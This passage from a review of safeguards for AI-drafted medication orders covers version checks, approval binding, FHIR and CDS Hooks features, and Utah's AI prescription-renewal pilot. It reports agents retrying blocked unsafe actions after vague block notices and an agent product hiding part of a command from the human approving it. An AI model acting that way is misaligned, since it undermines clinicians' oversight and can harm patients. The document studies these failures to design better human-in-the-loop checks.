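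Adding the missing condition fixes most of the problem. For the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues added a condition that no other job was using the file. The new check worked in all 100 trials in which the other job registered its use before the deletion began. In another 100 trials, the registration and deletion overlapped, and the check failed every time because it read a slightly older version of the data. Making both programs wait for the same lock prevented all the unsafe deletions and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

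An overlap that short would be rare between an epidural booking and a drug order, so the hospital's harder job would be to think of the condition at all. The lock would matter more when a clinician approves two orders together, such as a potassium infusion and a drug that raises potassium.

A check can also fail even when the right condition is on its list. Zheng and colleagues deliberately broke the condition check in nine ways. When it read permissions from an old stored copy, it let through every action whose permission had changed. When it looked up the right kind of fact for the wrong item, it let through 36% of the unsafe actions. A medication check could fail similarly by reading last night's copy of the allergy list or another patient's kidney function. Some conditions also overlapped. Removing the one on data integrity made no difference because the check for duplicate actions stopped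 the same cases.

### Where the version number comes from

A version check compares the number of the version the agent read with that of the current version. The software can take the first number from its own log of what it sent the agent, or it can ask the agent to include the number in its proposal. It should use the log, because language models sometimes copy numbers incorrectly.

Suppose the agent reads version 17 of a patient's record, with a clearance of 45, but writes "version 18" in its proposal. The laboratory then posts a clearance of 26, which creates version 18. The check compares 18 with 18 and allows the order. It would have blocked the order if it had used the version number in the software's log, which was 17.

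Zheng and colleagues measured this with 3,456 proposals from three small models. The check let unsafe actions through on 4.9% of decisions when the models supplied the version numbers, and on none when the numbers came from the log. All of the failures came from one model, Phi-4-mini, which wrote the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and got unsafe actions through on 14.7% of decisions. For two larger models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 0.1% and 1.1%.

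The best current models would probably make this mistake even less often. But the log already has the right number, so a hospital has no reason to accept even a 0.1% failure rate.

The software also has to tell the agent why it blocked an action. When the notice mentioned only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, models retried the unsafe action after 48% of blocks. When the notice named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried it after 1.6%.

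### Binding an approval to the facts behind it

Bhadane and colleagues tested their proposal to recheck the basis of each approval before acting. They wrote 42 cases by hand, mostly about insurance, each a list of events such as a new damage estimate, an approval or a request to pay. A program replayed each case under two sets of rules. Under the first, it checked an action only when the agent proposed it. Under the second, it cancelled an approval if anything the approval was based on changed, and then decided again.

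| | Checked once | Bound to its basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse effects, among 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Sound cases held needlessly, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The fall from 15 to 1 is much less impressive than it looks, because the comparison system never rechecked anything. In all 15 cases, an approval was valid at first and a later event invalidated it, so that system was bound to fail. It did stop the other eight actions, which were already wrong when the agent proposed them. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of the rules just before payment could also have caught many of the 15, but they didn't test one.

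The authors wrote both the rules and the cases, so the replay mostly shows that their software works as designed. Two of the four authors use email addresses at RunCtrl, a company apparently named after the "runtime control" that the paper proposes, so they may have a commercial interest in the results.

The one remaining adverse effect came from a change that occurred after the software had sent the action but before the action was complete. The software then compensated for it. A hospital has a similar gap between executing an order and giving the first dose. If the new clearance result arrives while the enoxaparin is still in the pharmacy, someone can cancel the order.

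Escalations rose from 12% of actions to 33%, which would be alarming in a real queue. A hospital should see a smaller rise, because the cases contain about one invalidated approval for every three actions, far more than a hospital should have. In the earlier made-up example, a six-hour wait made about 2 proposals in 100 wrong. If escalations rose in proportion to wrong proposals, they would increase by only one or two per 100.

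In the unnecessary hold, the software required a new decision after an amount changed, even though the amount stayed within the same approval limit. This is a more realistic warning for medication orders, where the equivalent is a creatinine clearance that falls from 45 to 38 mL/min without crossing a dosing cutoff.

The choice of which facts to check matters as much here as it did in ShiftGuard. Bhadane and colleagues added five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each. Software that treated every change to the case as relevant made 74 repeat decisions and needlessly cancelled five approvals. Software that checked only the facts behind the decision made no repeat decisions and cancelled no approvals needlessly. Both versions caught all 15 invalidated approvals in the original cases, but the researchers had specified exactly which facts the narrower version should check.

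### A test with simulated medical devices

*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes the experiment closest to patient care. The gateway sits between an agent and bedside equipment such as a patient monitor or a ventilator. The agent can read measurements and alarms and propose changes, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen level to 45%. The gateway checks whether the setting is within the permitted range, the device is the right one, and the readings are recent and valid.

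Each proposal includes the version of the device's state it is based on, the exact setting, the policy in force and an expiry time. The gateway repeats its checks when a person approves the proposal. If the state has changed or the proposal has expired, the gateway rejects it, and the approver can't override the rejection. In one test, the gateway rejected a proposal based on version 1 of the device's state after version 2 had become current. In another, it rejected a proposal based on a reading older than the five-second limit.

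The gateway gave the expected result in all 14 tests with changing or faulty data and in all seven tests of the approval process. The tests were few, used simulated devices and involved no clinicians. The gateway also never carries out a proposal, even an approved one, so the tests couldn't show whether a device might change between the last check and the new setting taking effect.

The version check would be hard to use with a live monitor. If every heartbeat reading created a new version, the state would change many times before a nurse finished reading a proposal, and the gateway would reject almost every proposal, including those unrelated to heart rate. A five-second limit would be far too short for the enoxaparin order because the laboratory may measure kidney function only once or twice a day.

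### An expiry time that depends on the patient

A sensible expiry time would be short for a patient close to a safety limit and long for one who is stable and far from it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculate one from recent readings:

validity period = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent volatility.

The volatility is a running average of how much the value changes between readings, whether up or down. At each new reading, the software adds 10% of the latest change to 90% of the previous average. The answer is a number of readings, rounded down and capped at a fixed maximum. It is zero if the value has already reached the limit. As with the wait in a review queue, the software counts an approval's age from when it took the reading, not from when the approval was given.

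The two patients below are invented. Both have a clearance of 45, measured every 12 hours, and the clearance limit for the enoxaparin dose is 30. The first patient's clearance has been falling by 4 at each measurement for long enough that the average fall has settled at 4. The second patient's clearance was constant until the latest result.

| | Steady fall | Sudden fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last four results | 57, 53, 49, 45 | 57, 57, 57, 45 |
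| Distance from the limit | 15 | 15 |
| Volatility | 4 | 1.2 |
| Validity period | 3 results, or 36 hours | 12 results, or 6 days |
| Time to fall below 30 if the latest fall continues | 48 hours | 24 hours |

The formula works for the first patient, whose approval expires 12 hours before the dose becomes too high. It is dangerously wrong for the second patient, because the long stable period keeps the average low just when the kidneys have started to fail, so the approval would last five days too long. A maximum of, say, 12 hours would prevent the worst of this, but the formula would then matter much less.

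The formula can fail even more simply if something changes after the approval. The man with the clot could have had the same results as the first patient and a validity period of 36 hours, but the laboratory reported a clearance of 26 after three and a half hours. Shraga and colleagues warn that an abrupt change can outpace the estimate. The formula also can't be applied to another clinician starting heparin, because a drug is either on the medicine list or not, which leaves no distance from a limit to measure.

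The 10% weight is probably too low for hospital data. It suits a machine that produces a reading every few seconds, but a patient may have only a handful of kidney results. If the first patient's average had started at zero three results earlier, it would have reached only 1.1, and the validity period would have been 13 results instead of 3.

Shraga and colleagues tested the formula on five simulated computer systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. They counted how many initially correct approvals had become wrong eight time steps later.

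| Simulated system | Expired without the validity period | Expired with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% |
| Online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job assignment | 3.4% | 0.6% |

These percentages cover only the approvals that each method let through, so a method could score well by refusing nearly everything. A simpler rule that used only the distance from the limit let through no expired approvals in any of the systems. In the sensor network, though, that rule lowered the average performance score from -960 to -1,050 and a fixed deadline lowered it to -1,200, while the validity period kept it at -960. This is good evidence that the formula wasn't simply refusing too much, but Shraga and colleagues measured performance in only one of the five systems.

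The systems also had a fallback action for when an approval expired. A hospital would need an equivalent, because leaving a clot untreated is also dangerous. If the enoxaparin proposal expired at 11:00, the software would have to alert someone who could check the patient and write a new order soon, instead of just removing the proposal from the queue.

### One complete, current justification

The checks so far all test whether the facts have changed or still meet a condition. But an approval can lapse even if the facts stay the same. A doctor might approve the enoxaparin and then withdraw her approval a minute later because she wants to ask a surgeon first. Clearance and the medicine list would be unchanged, so a version check on them would pass.

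Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes a broader rule. The software may carry out an action only if it has at least one complete, current justification for that exact action, and it must check this in the same step that carries out the action. A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | For the enoxaparin order |
| --- | --- |
| A live approval | A doctor has approved the order and hasn't withdrawn her approval |
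| Current facts | Clearance and the medicine list are the ones she approved it on |
| Finished prerequisites | Any second signature that the hospital requires is in place |
| A match with the exact action | The order is for this patient, at this dose and frequency |
| A permitted route | The hospital still allows the agent to propose anticoagulants |

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose Dr A approves the order at a clearance of 45. The clearance then falls to 38, and Dr B approves the same order on the new result but later withdraws her approval because of the planned epidural. Software that checks each part separately would find a live approval from Dr A and an approval based on the current clearance from Dr B. It would let the order through even though no live approval was based on the clearance of 38.

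Checking that the action exactly matches what was approved also guards against an error that can happen without any delay. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 published security flaws in three AI agent products. In 12 of the flaws, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. One product hid part of a command from the person approving it. An order screen that showed "enoxaparin 80 mg" but not "every 12 hours" would have the same fault. Most of the 17 flaws came from one product, so they don't show how common the problem is.

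On three small computer services, each method was tested on 12 actions with a valid justification and 12 without. With no check, all 12 unjustified actions went through. Rechecking the data just before acting let nine through. Three of them lost their approval after the recheck, and the other six had problems the recheck didn't cover, such as a forged approval. Checking the full justification in the same step as the action stopped all 12 and let every justified action through.

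A hospital may keep approvals and orders in separate systems, which makes it difficult to check an approval and change the order in a single step. Santos-Grueiro had the approval system issue a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The system holding the data checked the permit as it made the change. In 300 test requests, this stopped every action whose approval had been withdrawn, while a version check on the data missed all of them. However, if a doctor withdraws her approval after the permit is issued, the order can still go through until the permit expires, and the 300 requests didn't test that case.

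The rule can also be too strict. In a test with LangChain, the agent software that carried out outdated requests, the new check refused 69 changes. Because the check was designed to tie each approval to the whole ticket, 16 of those refusals were caused by edits to parts of the ticket that the agent hadn't read.

Approving several actions together makes this worse. When 16 requests tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded, because it created a new version that made the other 15 out of date. A doctor who approved 16 admission orders for one patient could have the same problem if each approval depended on the version of the whole record.

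Computer-checked proofs show that the rule works if every change passes through the check and the policy lists every relevant fact. In a hospital, the second requirement raises the epidural problem again.

### Missed hazards and needless repeat approvals

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent proposes an £80 refund to a customer when the limit is £100, then waits for approval. The refund is still fine if the limit drops to £90, but the software should block it if the limit drops to £50 or a colleague issues the refund first.

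Lyu and colleagues ran 15 cases of this kind 210,000 times in total, and 84,000 of the runs involved a harmless change. A version check stopped every unsafe action but also sent back all 84,000 harmless ones. Rechecking only the conditions a change affected also stopped every unsafe action but sent back none of the harmless ones. The developers wrote the conditions and scored the results by the same rules, so the test cannot show whether they forgot any conditions.

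In the earlier made-up example, with 100 proposals a day and six-hour waits, about 11 proposals would go stale each day, and about 2 of those would be wrong. A version check on the basis would send back all 11, so clinicians would repeat about 9 approvals a day unnecessarily, which would take about 45 minutes at five minutes each.

A condition check would avoid that work if its list were complete. If the list missed one dangerous change in ten, the check would fail to stop about 80 wrong orders a year. Reviewers and pharmacists would catch many of them, but at the earlier rates about three patients a year would be harmed. Spending 45 minutes a day to prevent that seems worthwhile for anticoagulants, but probably not for a drug that rarely harms anyone.

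This comparison overstates the benefit of the version check because it assumes that clinicians take every repeat approval seriously. About 80% of the check's blocks would be false alarms. According to the researcher who studied duplicate orders, doctors tend to start ignoring warnings when 15% are false alarms. A doctor who expects most blocks to be pointless may approve the order again without opening the record, in which case the check doesn't protect the patient.

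The two checks can be combined. In the system by Lyu and colleagues, a developer can write conditions for some facts and mark others as irrelevant, and the software sends the proposal back if anything else changes. If clearance fell to 38, the enoxaparin order would still proceed because a condition covers that change. An unexpected new entry in the medicine list would send the order back, even if nobody had written a condition for that drug. If conditions covered half of the harmless changes, needless repeat approvals would fall from nine a day to four or five.

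This combination would probably also have stopped three of the five unlisted hazards in ShiftGuard, because those three changed the record the agent had read. It would still miss the epidural unless the agent read the procedure schedule before proposing the order. A hospital could require the agent to read the schedule for every anticoagulant, but then each routine schedule change would send proposals back until someone wrote a condition for it.

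## Product manuals and data standards: the workflow designs in use

A hospital can check for stale proposals only if its EHR has a point in the workflow where the check can run. Vendors' manuals and published data standards show what current systems can do, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment. A manual shows that a feature exists, but not whether a hospital has it switched on, whether it works well, or whether doctors click past it. Most of the features below handle orders written by people, and only a few involve orders drafted by AI.

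### Proposed orders in Oracle Health

Oracle Health's EHR has something close to a review queue. Oracle's release notes, *Medications and Orders 26.04.01*, list proposed orders among the new features. One user proposes an order, and the software routes it to a physician, who accepts or rejects it. The feature is for proposals from colleagues, but an agent's proposals could presumably be routed the same way.

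Accepting a proposal is much quicker than rejecting it. According to Oracle, a doctor can accept directly from the order's row in a list. To reject, she has to open the details page, select "Reject", pick a reason and confirm. This design makes sense if nearly all proposals are sound, but it means the doctor could accept the enoxaparin order at 13:00 without opening the details page. If the list of reasons included "facts have changed", a hospital could count the invalidated proposals its doctors catch.

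Withdrawal needs someone to act, which a finished agent can't do unless software restarts it.

The same release also removed surgery requests from the Medications and Orders page, one of the two pages with an accept button. This shortens the page, but if the man with the clot needed his epidural for an operation, a doctor accepting the enoxaparin there would not see the surgery request on the same page.

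Oracle's new pregnancy and breastfeeding warnings appear when a user places a medication order. If they appear only then, the person who proposes the order sees them but the person who accepts it may not, and a pregnancy test that comes back positive between the two steps would not trigger a warning. Oracle's software also shows some alerts when a doctor signs, which is a better time to catch a change. A hospital using proposed orders should test which of its warnings run again at acceptance.

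### A check at the moment of saving

Ontada makes software for cancer clinics, including a medication administration record where nurses mark drugs as given. Previously, a nurse could do this even after a colleague had withdrawn approval of the whole drug regimen in another window. Ontada's *MAR* says the software now checks the regimen's approval when the nurse saves an entry. If approval has been withdrawn, the nurse gets an alert and has to refresh the screen before continuing.

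This is a condition check on authority, and it should cause few false alarms because each alert means that someone has withdrawn an approval. It protects the record, but if the nurse gives the drug before recording it, the alert comes after the dose and may not protect the patient.

The check also covers only one fact. A regimen can stay approved while the patient's platelet count falls.

### Orders drafted by AI

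According to Epic, its AI Charting software listens to a patient's visit, drafts the note and queues orders based on the conversation. Healthcare Dive reported that clinicians have to review the orders before the software places them. Epic had more than 42% of the US market for acute care hospitals in 2024, so many doctors will probably first encounter AI-drafted orders through AI Charting. The newer Ergo Visit, which uses the same listening software, is at a much earlier stage. Four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana started using it on 3 August 2026, according to Epic.

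These orders come from a conversation the clinician took part in. If she reviews them before the patient leaves, they are a few minutes old and she already knows most of the facts. If she catches up on her charts at 20:00, an order from a 09:00 visit is 11 hours old, though an outpatient's medicines rarely change that fast.

Microsoft's DAX Copilot also picks out possible orders from a recorded visit. *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* explains that each one appears as a line of text, which the clinician can edit as a reminder or copy into the EHR's order search. A line of text saves less work than a draft order, but it is less dangerous when stale because the clinician still has to create the order in the EHR, where the usual warnings can use current data.

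Oracle advertises AI agents that draft notes and orders. It lists several other features only as planned, including one that tracks whether a patient is ready to go home. That feature would be useful for enoxaparin because the 1.5 mg per kilogram regimen is for hospital patients.

Outside agents may soon get more access. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Epic plans to let them connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI software to reach data and tools. An Epic executive did not say in which month these incoming connections would be released or which functions they would offer. Brendan Keeler, who works on connecting health record systems, pointed out that MCP would still be limited to what the EHR makes available.

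To handle stale proposals, an agent would need to learn of new results and be able to withdraw its own proposals. If it could only add proposals, the queue would grow and clinicians would have to remove the stale ones themselves.

### Orders that wait after signing

In Epic, an order that a clinician signs now for someone else to release later is "signed and held". At Houston Methodist, a banner appears when a patient has such orders for the floor nurse to release, and clicking the banner opens the release screen (Houston Methodist's *Signed & Held Orders Banners Enhanced*). The banner would be a good place to show what has changed since the clinician signed, because the nurse may be the last person to see the order before it takes effect.

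Some systems already set a condition for releasing orders, but it is not always a clinical one. For research visits at Brigham and Women's, a Boston hospital, staff can release a patient's orders only after the patient has checked in, so that the charges go to the right account. Check-in also confirms that the patient has arrived, but it does not detect clinical problems such as failing kidneys.

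In CPSI's EHR, a provider can electronically sign a nurse's future order only before its release, according to the company's *Future Orders FAQ*. A check at signing would therefore miss any change between signing and release. When someone releases orders written before a patient's admission, Evident, part of the same company, sends them to a verification queue, which adds a second review after the wait.

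The quality of that second look depends on how people use the queue. Evident's *Verify Orders Queue* (2023) describes a "Verify All" button that verifies every order on the list. If an order needs attention, the software shows an additional screen first. A hospital could use such a screen for stale orders, so that staff could review them separately and verify the rest together. Without it, staff could use "Verify All" to approve 30 old orders at once.

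Active orders commonly have expiry times. In *West Region Health Informatics Go Live Tips & Tricks* (2023), a tip sheet for hospital staff, heart monitoring orders expire after 48 hours, or after 4 hours if they are temporary bridging orders. Doctors have to reorder before then if the patient still needs monitoring. The University of California's version of Epic now stops continuous orders automatically when they expire, according to its *APeX Spring 2025 Upgrade* (2025).

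A 48-hour limit would be too long for most proposals. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 changes per hour, 62% would be stale by then.

### What FHIR's version check covers

FHIR stores a medication order in a record called MedicationRequest. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* defines the record for both hospital and outpatient care. It has separate fields for intent, such as "proposal" or "order", and status, such as "draft". One of HL7's examples is an unsigned amoxicillin prescription with the intent "order" and the status "draft". Some agents will probably save their work as draft orders, so software that looks for waiting AI proposals should search for draft orders as well as records with the intent "proposal".

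FHIR also has a version check. When software reads a record, the server sends the record's version number with it. When the software later changes the record, it can send that number back in a field called If-Match. If the record has moved to a newer version, the server refuses the change and returns error 412, as HL7 specifies. (HL7 calls this a "version aware update". Its "conditional update" is a different feature that finds the record to change by searching for it.)

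This works well when two people edit the same order. If a colleague changed the enoxaparin proposal to 60 mg at noon, the proposal would move from version 1 to version 2, and the server would reject a change based on version 1. But the 10:30 laboratory result doesn't change the proposal. The laboratory normally files each result as a new record, so the earlier result's record doesn't change either.

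| Record | Version at 07:00 | Version at 13:00 | Result of a version check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enoxaparin proposal | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Creatinine result the agent read | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| New creatinine result | Doesn't exist | 1 | Nothing to compare |
| Heparin order | Doesn't exist | 1 | Nothing to compare |

The order would therefore still pass a check of every record the agent had read. The version check on the basis, described earlier, would block it only if the software also looked for new records. The software could repeat the agent's searches, such as those for the patient's latest creatinine result and all active medication orders, and compare the answers with those from 07:00.

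A version check on the old result helps if the laboratory corrects that result. HL7 gives the example of a laboratory changing a result from "preliminary" to "final", which updates the existing record. So a full check needs to compare the versions of the records the agent read and also run a new search.

HL7 recommends versioning but doesn't require it, because many systems in use don't support it and would be hard to rebuild. Each server has to declare whether it supports versioning and, if so, whether it also checks versions on updates. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* documents the full check, and NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* also describes using the version number to stop one program from overwriting another's changes. A hospital should check its own server's declaration before relying on either feature.

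A server that keeps old versions of records would also help with measurement, because an auditor could retrieve the order or result as the agent read it. This would avoid the problem at Wake Forest, where the reporting database overwrote the original infusion rates. But HL7 allows servers to reject requests for old versions, so the hospital may still need to save its own copy.

### Running the checks again at signing

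CDS Hooks is a standard that lets an EHR call external decision support at particular points in a clinician's work. The most relevant point here is "order-sign", which HL7's *CDS Hooks Library* describes as one of the last events before an order stops being a draft.

Suppose the doctor goes to sign the enoxaparin order at 12:58. The EHR sends the decision-support service her identity, the patient's identity and the full draft order. It doesn't automatically send laboratory results, but the service can either arrange in advance for the EHR to include the latest creatinine result and the active medicines or look them up itself. HL7's *CDS Hooks* requires any data the EHR includes to match what the service would get by querying the server directly, so an EHR that sent saved values from 07:00 would break the standard.

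The service then applies its rules and returns one or more "cards". One card might show a warning that clearance is now 26 and a suggested once-daily dose, and another might show a warning about the heparin. The doctor can accept a suggestion or override the card, with or without giving a reason.

This can recheck any fact the service can look up, whether or not the agent read it at 07:00. It has several limits, though.

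A card is a warning. The service can also propose an action for the EHR to carry out automatically, such as deleting the draft order. The EHR controls whether the card is shown and whether the action is carried out, so a hospital that wants a firm block has to arrange it with its EHR vendor.

HL7 suggests that services respond in about half a second. That is long enough for a rule about clearance but too short for an agent that needs minutes to read a record. The service can also access only the data that the doctor has permission to see. If she can't open the operating theatre's schedule, the service can't check it either.

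The EHR sends draft orders only from the current ordering session. If the doctor signs a potassium infusion and leaves an order for a potassium-raising drug in the queue for later, the service won't receive the second order unless it searches for it. "Order-sign" runs when an order is signed, and again if someone revises and re-signs it, but it may not run when a nurse releases the signed order hours later.

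In CDS Hooks, error 412 means that the service couldn't get the data it needed, but FHIR uses the same number when a version has changed. Software that confused the two might tell a doctor that the record had changed when the service hadn't been able to check it. The hospital also has to decide whether the doctor can sign the order while the service is down.

HL7 treats stale guidance as a safety risk. A service can't correct or withdraw a card it has returned until the EHR calls it again. HL7 tells EHRs that keep old cards on the screen to take care that the cards don't harm patients, and recommends removing them when the service returns new ones. HL7 also asks developers for advice on balancing speed against the safety problems of stale guidance, so this part of the standard is clearly unfinished.

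A developer posting as dennispatterson (2018) pointed out in *Managing resource contention* that a card suggesting a change to an existing order had no equivalent of If-Match, so accepting it late could overwrite someone else's change. Suggested actions in the current version still have no field for a version number. A suggested change also contains the whole order, including the parts that stay the same. Suppose a card from 07:00 suggests adding a stop date to an active enoxaparin order, and a pharmacist then changes the order from twice a day to once. If the doctor accepts the card at 13:00, the EHR could restore the twice-daily dose when it adds the stop date.

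### Seven designs for the enoxaparin order

These features can support several workflows. In the table, someone has listed clearance and other anticoagulants as facts to check but has forgotten planned procedures. The doctor opens the proposal at 12:58, except in the last row, where she approves it at 07:05.

| Design | Clearance falls to 26 | Heparin starts | Epidural planned | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
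| Expires after 4 hours | Stopped, by luck | Stopped, by luck | Stopped, by luck | Sound proposals discarded |
| Recheck at signing | Caught | Caught | Missed | Alerts |
| Automatic withdrawal | Caught at 10:30 | Already withdrawn | Already withdrawn | Delay in treatment |
| List of changes | Caught if she reads it | Caught if she reads it | Caught if the list covers procedures | Reading time |
| Fastest-ageing first | Missed unless reviewed sooner | Missed unless reviewed sooner | Missed unless reviewed sooner | Longer waits for others |
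| Agent redrafts on opening | Caught if the agent finds it | Caught if the agent finds it | Caught if the agent reads the schedule | Waiting for the agent |
| Immediate approval | Happens after approval | Colleague can see the active order | Anaesthetists can see the active order | Interruptions |

A **fixed expiry** is the easiest design to build and explain. With a four-hour limit, the proposal would have lapsed at 11:00, so nobody could have approved it at 13:00, but a doctor could still have approved the wrong dose at 10:45. At 0.02 changes per hour, 92% of the proposals that expired would still have matched the record. Proposals drafted at 03:00 would expire before a day team starting at 08:00 could see them. Expiry is most useful as a backstop for changes nobody thought to list, provided someone gets a notice when a treatment lapses.

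**Rechecking at signing** catches the two listed changes just before they matter and leaves sound proposals alone. By then the doctor has spent time reviewing the order, so a warning wastes some of her work. If she has decided to approve the order, she may click past the warning.

**Automatic withdrawal** saves that time by removing the proposal as soon as the new result arrives. It needs software that monitors the record continuously, since a CDS Hooks service runs only when the EHR calls it. If the software withdrew proposals after any change to their basis, most of those withdrawn would still be sound, as with a version check, so it should act only on the listed conditions.

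The bigger danger, as with an expired proposal, is that nobody notices the proposal is gone and the clot goes untreated. In the example, a colleague happened to start heparin 45 minutes later. A mistaken result also causes more trouble here than with a recheck at signing, because the proposal is already gone by the time the laboratory corrects the error.

**A list of changes** leaves the judgement to the doctor. For the enoxaparin order, it might show "clearance 45, now 26" and "heparin started 11:15". If it includes procedures, it can also show the epidural without needing a rule about epidurals, and it doesn't block anything. But the doctor has to read the list and work out why each change matters. At 30 seconds per list, 100 proposals a day would take 50 minutes. Showing the list only for the 11 or so proposals whose basis has changed would take about 6 minutes, but the doctor would probably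 not see the epidural.

Sorting orders by how quickly they go out of date is different from sorting them by urgency. Niagara Health's system marks new routine orders in orange and urgent ones in red for nurses to review (*Review Orders*). A routine order for a patient with failing kidneys could still go out of date faster than an urgent one for a stable patient.

Suppose again that the basis for a proposal changes at a rate of 0.11 per hour for one patient in ten and 0.01 for the rest. If all 100 proposals wait six hours, about 10 go stale. If the fast-changing ones wait only one hour and the others wait about six and a half, about 7 go stale, and the number among the sickest patients falls from 5 to 1. Reviewers do no extra work. However, sorting doesn't detect changes, and it needs a decent guess about who will change, which can be hard to make because a patient like the man with the clot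 may have looked stable at 07:00. On a busy day, slow-ageing proposals could also stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely.

**Redrafting on opening** means the agent rereads the record when the doctor opens the proposal. It can produce a corrected order as well as a warning, and it isn't limited to a list of conditions. But agents often miss or fail to use new facts, as the earlier experiments found, and they can change an order when nothing has happened. The doctor also waits for each redraft. If each one takes a minute and she opens 100 proposals a day, she waits an hour and 40 minutes.

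The agent could avoid most of that delay by redrafting the next proposal while she reviews the current one. A five-minute head start leaves about a 1 in 600 chance of another change, which a quick recheck at signing could catch. Limited data access is a harder problem. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends giving each agent access only to the data it needs, which is good security practice. But an anticoagulant agent without access to the procedure schedule will miss the epidural every time it rereads the record.

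**Immediate approval** would have suited the man with the clot, who shouldn't have waited six hours for treatment. If a doctor had approved the order at 07:05 and a nurse had given the first injection at 08:00, the second would have been due at 20:00. A clearance of 26 changes how often he should get 80 mg but not the size of each dose, so the first injection would still have been correct. The doctors would have had more than nine hours between the new result and the second injection to change the schedule.

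Immediate approval also makes the order visible to other people. The colleague who started heparin at 11:15 could have seen enoxaparin on the active list, and so could the anaesthetists planning the epidural. They might still have missed it, but they could not see a proposal waiting in a queue. However, each immediate approval interrupts a clinician. A hospital might tolerate ten urgent proposals a day, but 100 would defeat the purpose of having a queue. By contrast, some renewals of long-standing prescriptions may not need a clinician to approve each one.

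### The cost in alerts

Rechecking at signing can add alerts, and doctors already see too many. Several services can respond to the same signature. HL7's examples are a price check and a check on whether an insurer needs to authorise a treatment. HL7 leaves open how an EHR should handle their overlapping cards, so a warning that clearance has fallen to 26 could appear below a message about a cheaper drug.

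The number of false alarms depends on which orders the service checks. At 16 prescriptions per patient per day, doctors in a 400-bed hospital sign about 6,400 orders a day. If the service checks them all and wrongly warns about 1%, doctors see 64 false alarms a day. If it checks only the 100 drafted by AI, they see one false alarm a day. With six-hour waits, about two of those 100 proposals would be wrong, so most warnings about AI-drafted orders would be worth reading.

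Wetterneck's estimate that doctors ignore warnings when more than 15% are false gives a rough target. Suppose the service catches 90% of the wrong proposals. With six-hour waits, it could raise at most about 40 false alarms per 10,000 proposals and stay within the 15% limit. With half-hour waits, it could raise only about 3, because there would be far fewer wrong proposals to find. A hospital that shortens its queue will therefore need a more precise check, or too many warnings will be false and its doctors will learn to ignore them.

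CDS Hooks has three levels of urgency, "info", "warning" and "critical", so not every warning has to interrupt the doctor. A fall in clearance from 45 to 38 could appear as a note beside the order, while a fall to 26 could trigger an alert that interrupts her before she signs. EHRs don't have to treat the levels differently, so the hospital would need to check whether its own does.

A hospital should also measure how doctors respond. An EHR can report to the service when a doctor accepts a suggestion or overrides a card, along with her reason for overriding it. It sends no report when she ignores the card, because she might still act on it later. If doctors saw 100 warnings, accepted 10, overrode 10 and ignored 80, the acceptance rate calculated from the reports would be 50%. The hospital would also have to count the warnings displayed to get the actual rate of 10%.

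## The Utah renewal pilot and the rules on who must approve

Utah is testing whether an AI service can renew some existing prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Doctronic, a company, runs the service, and Utah has waived some of its licensing rules to allow it. The pilot comes closer than any of the experiments to showing how AI-drafted orders work in real use. But its patients are at home with long-term conditions, so their clinical details usually change more slowly than those of the man with the clot.

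### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets out the pilot's terms. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The service then queries Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. The AI then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests she was due. If it decides a renewal is appropriate, it prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

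About 190 medicines are eligible. The list excludes injectables such as enoxaparin but includes apixaban, an anticoagulant tablet that treats the same kind of clot.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

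In every phase, the AI is supposed to send difficult cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the thresholds as 250 and 1,000 requests in each group of medicines. That would make the handover much slower, because the agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine groups. Physicians could then review 2,250 or more requests before release, rather than the requests from 250 patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in Phase 1 after about seven months.

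### What the reported results mean

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state, and the broadcaster KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the data, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The rest could include failed identity checks, medicines not on the list and cases the AI passed to a physician, but the totals don't separate these.

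Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. According to Fierce Healthcare's account of the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second one reviewed the case. The 97% counts cases where at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The 91% is a fairer measure of agreement, because the second review seems to have covered only the cases where the first physician hadn't agreed, so it could raise the figure but never lower it.

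We can learn little from either figure about changed facts, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had started to fail and she didn't know, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and it would count as a success.

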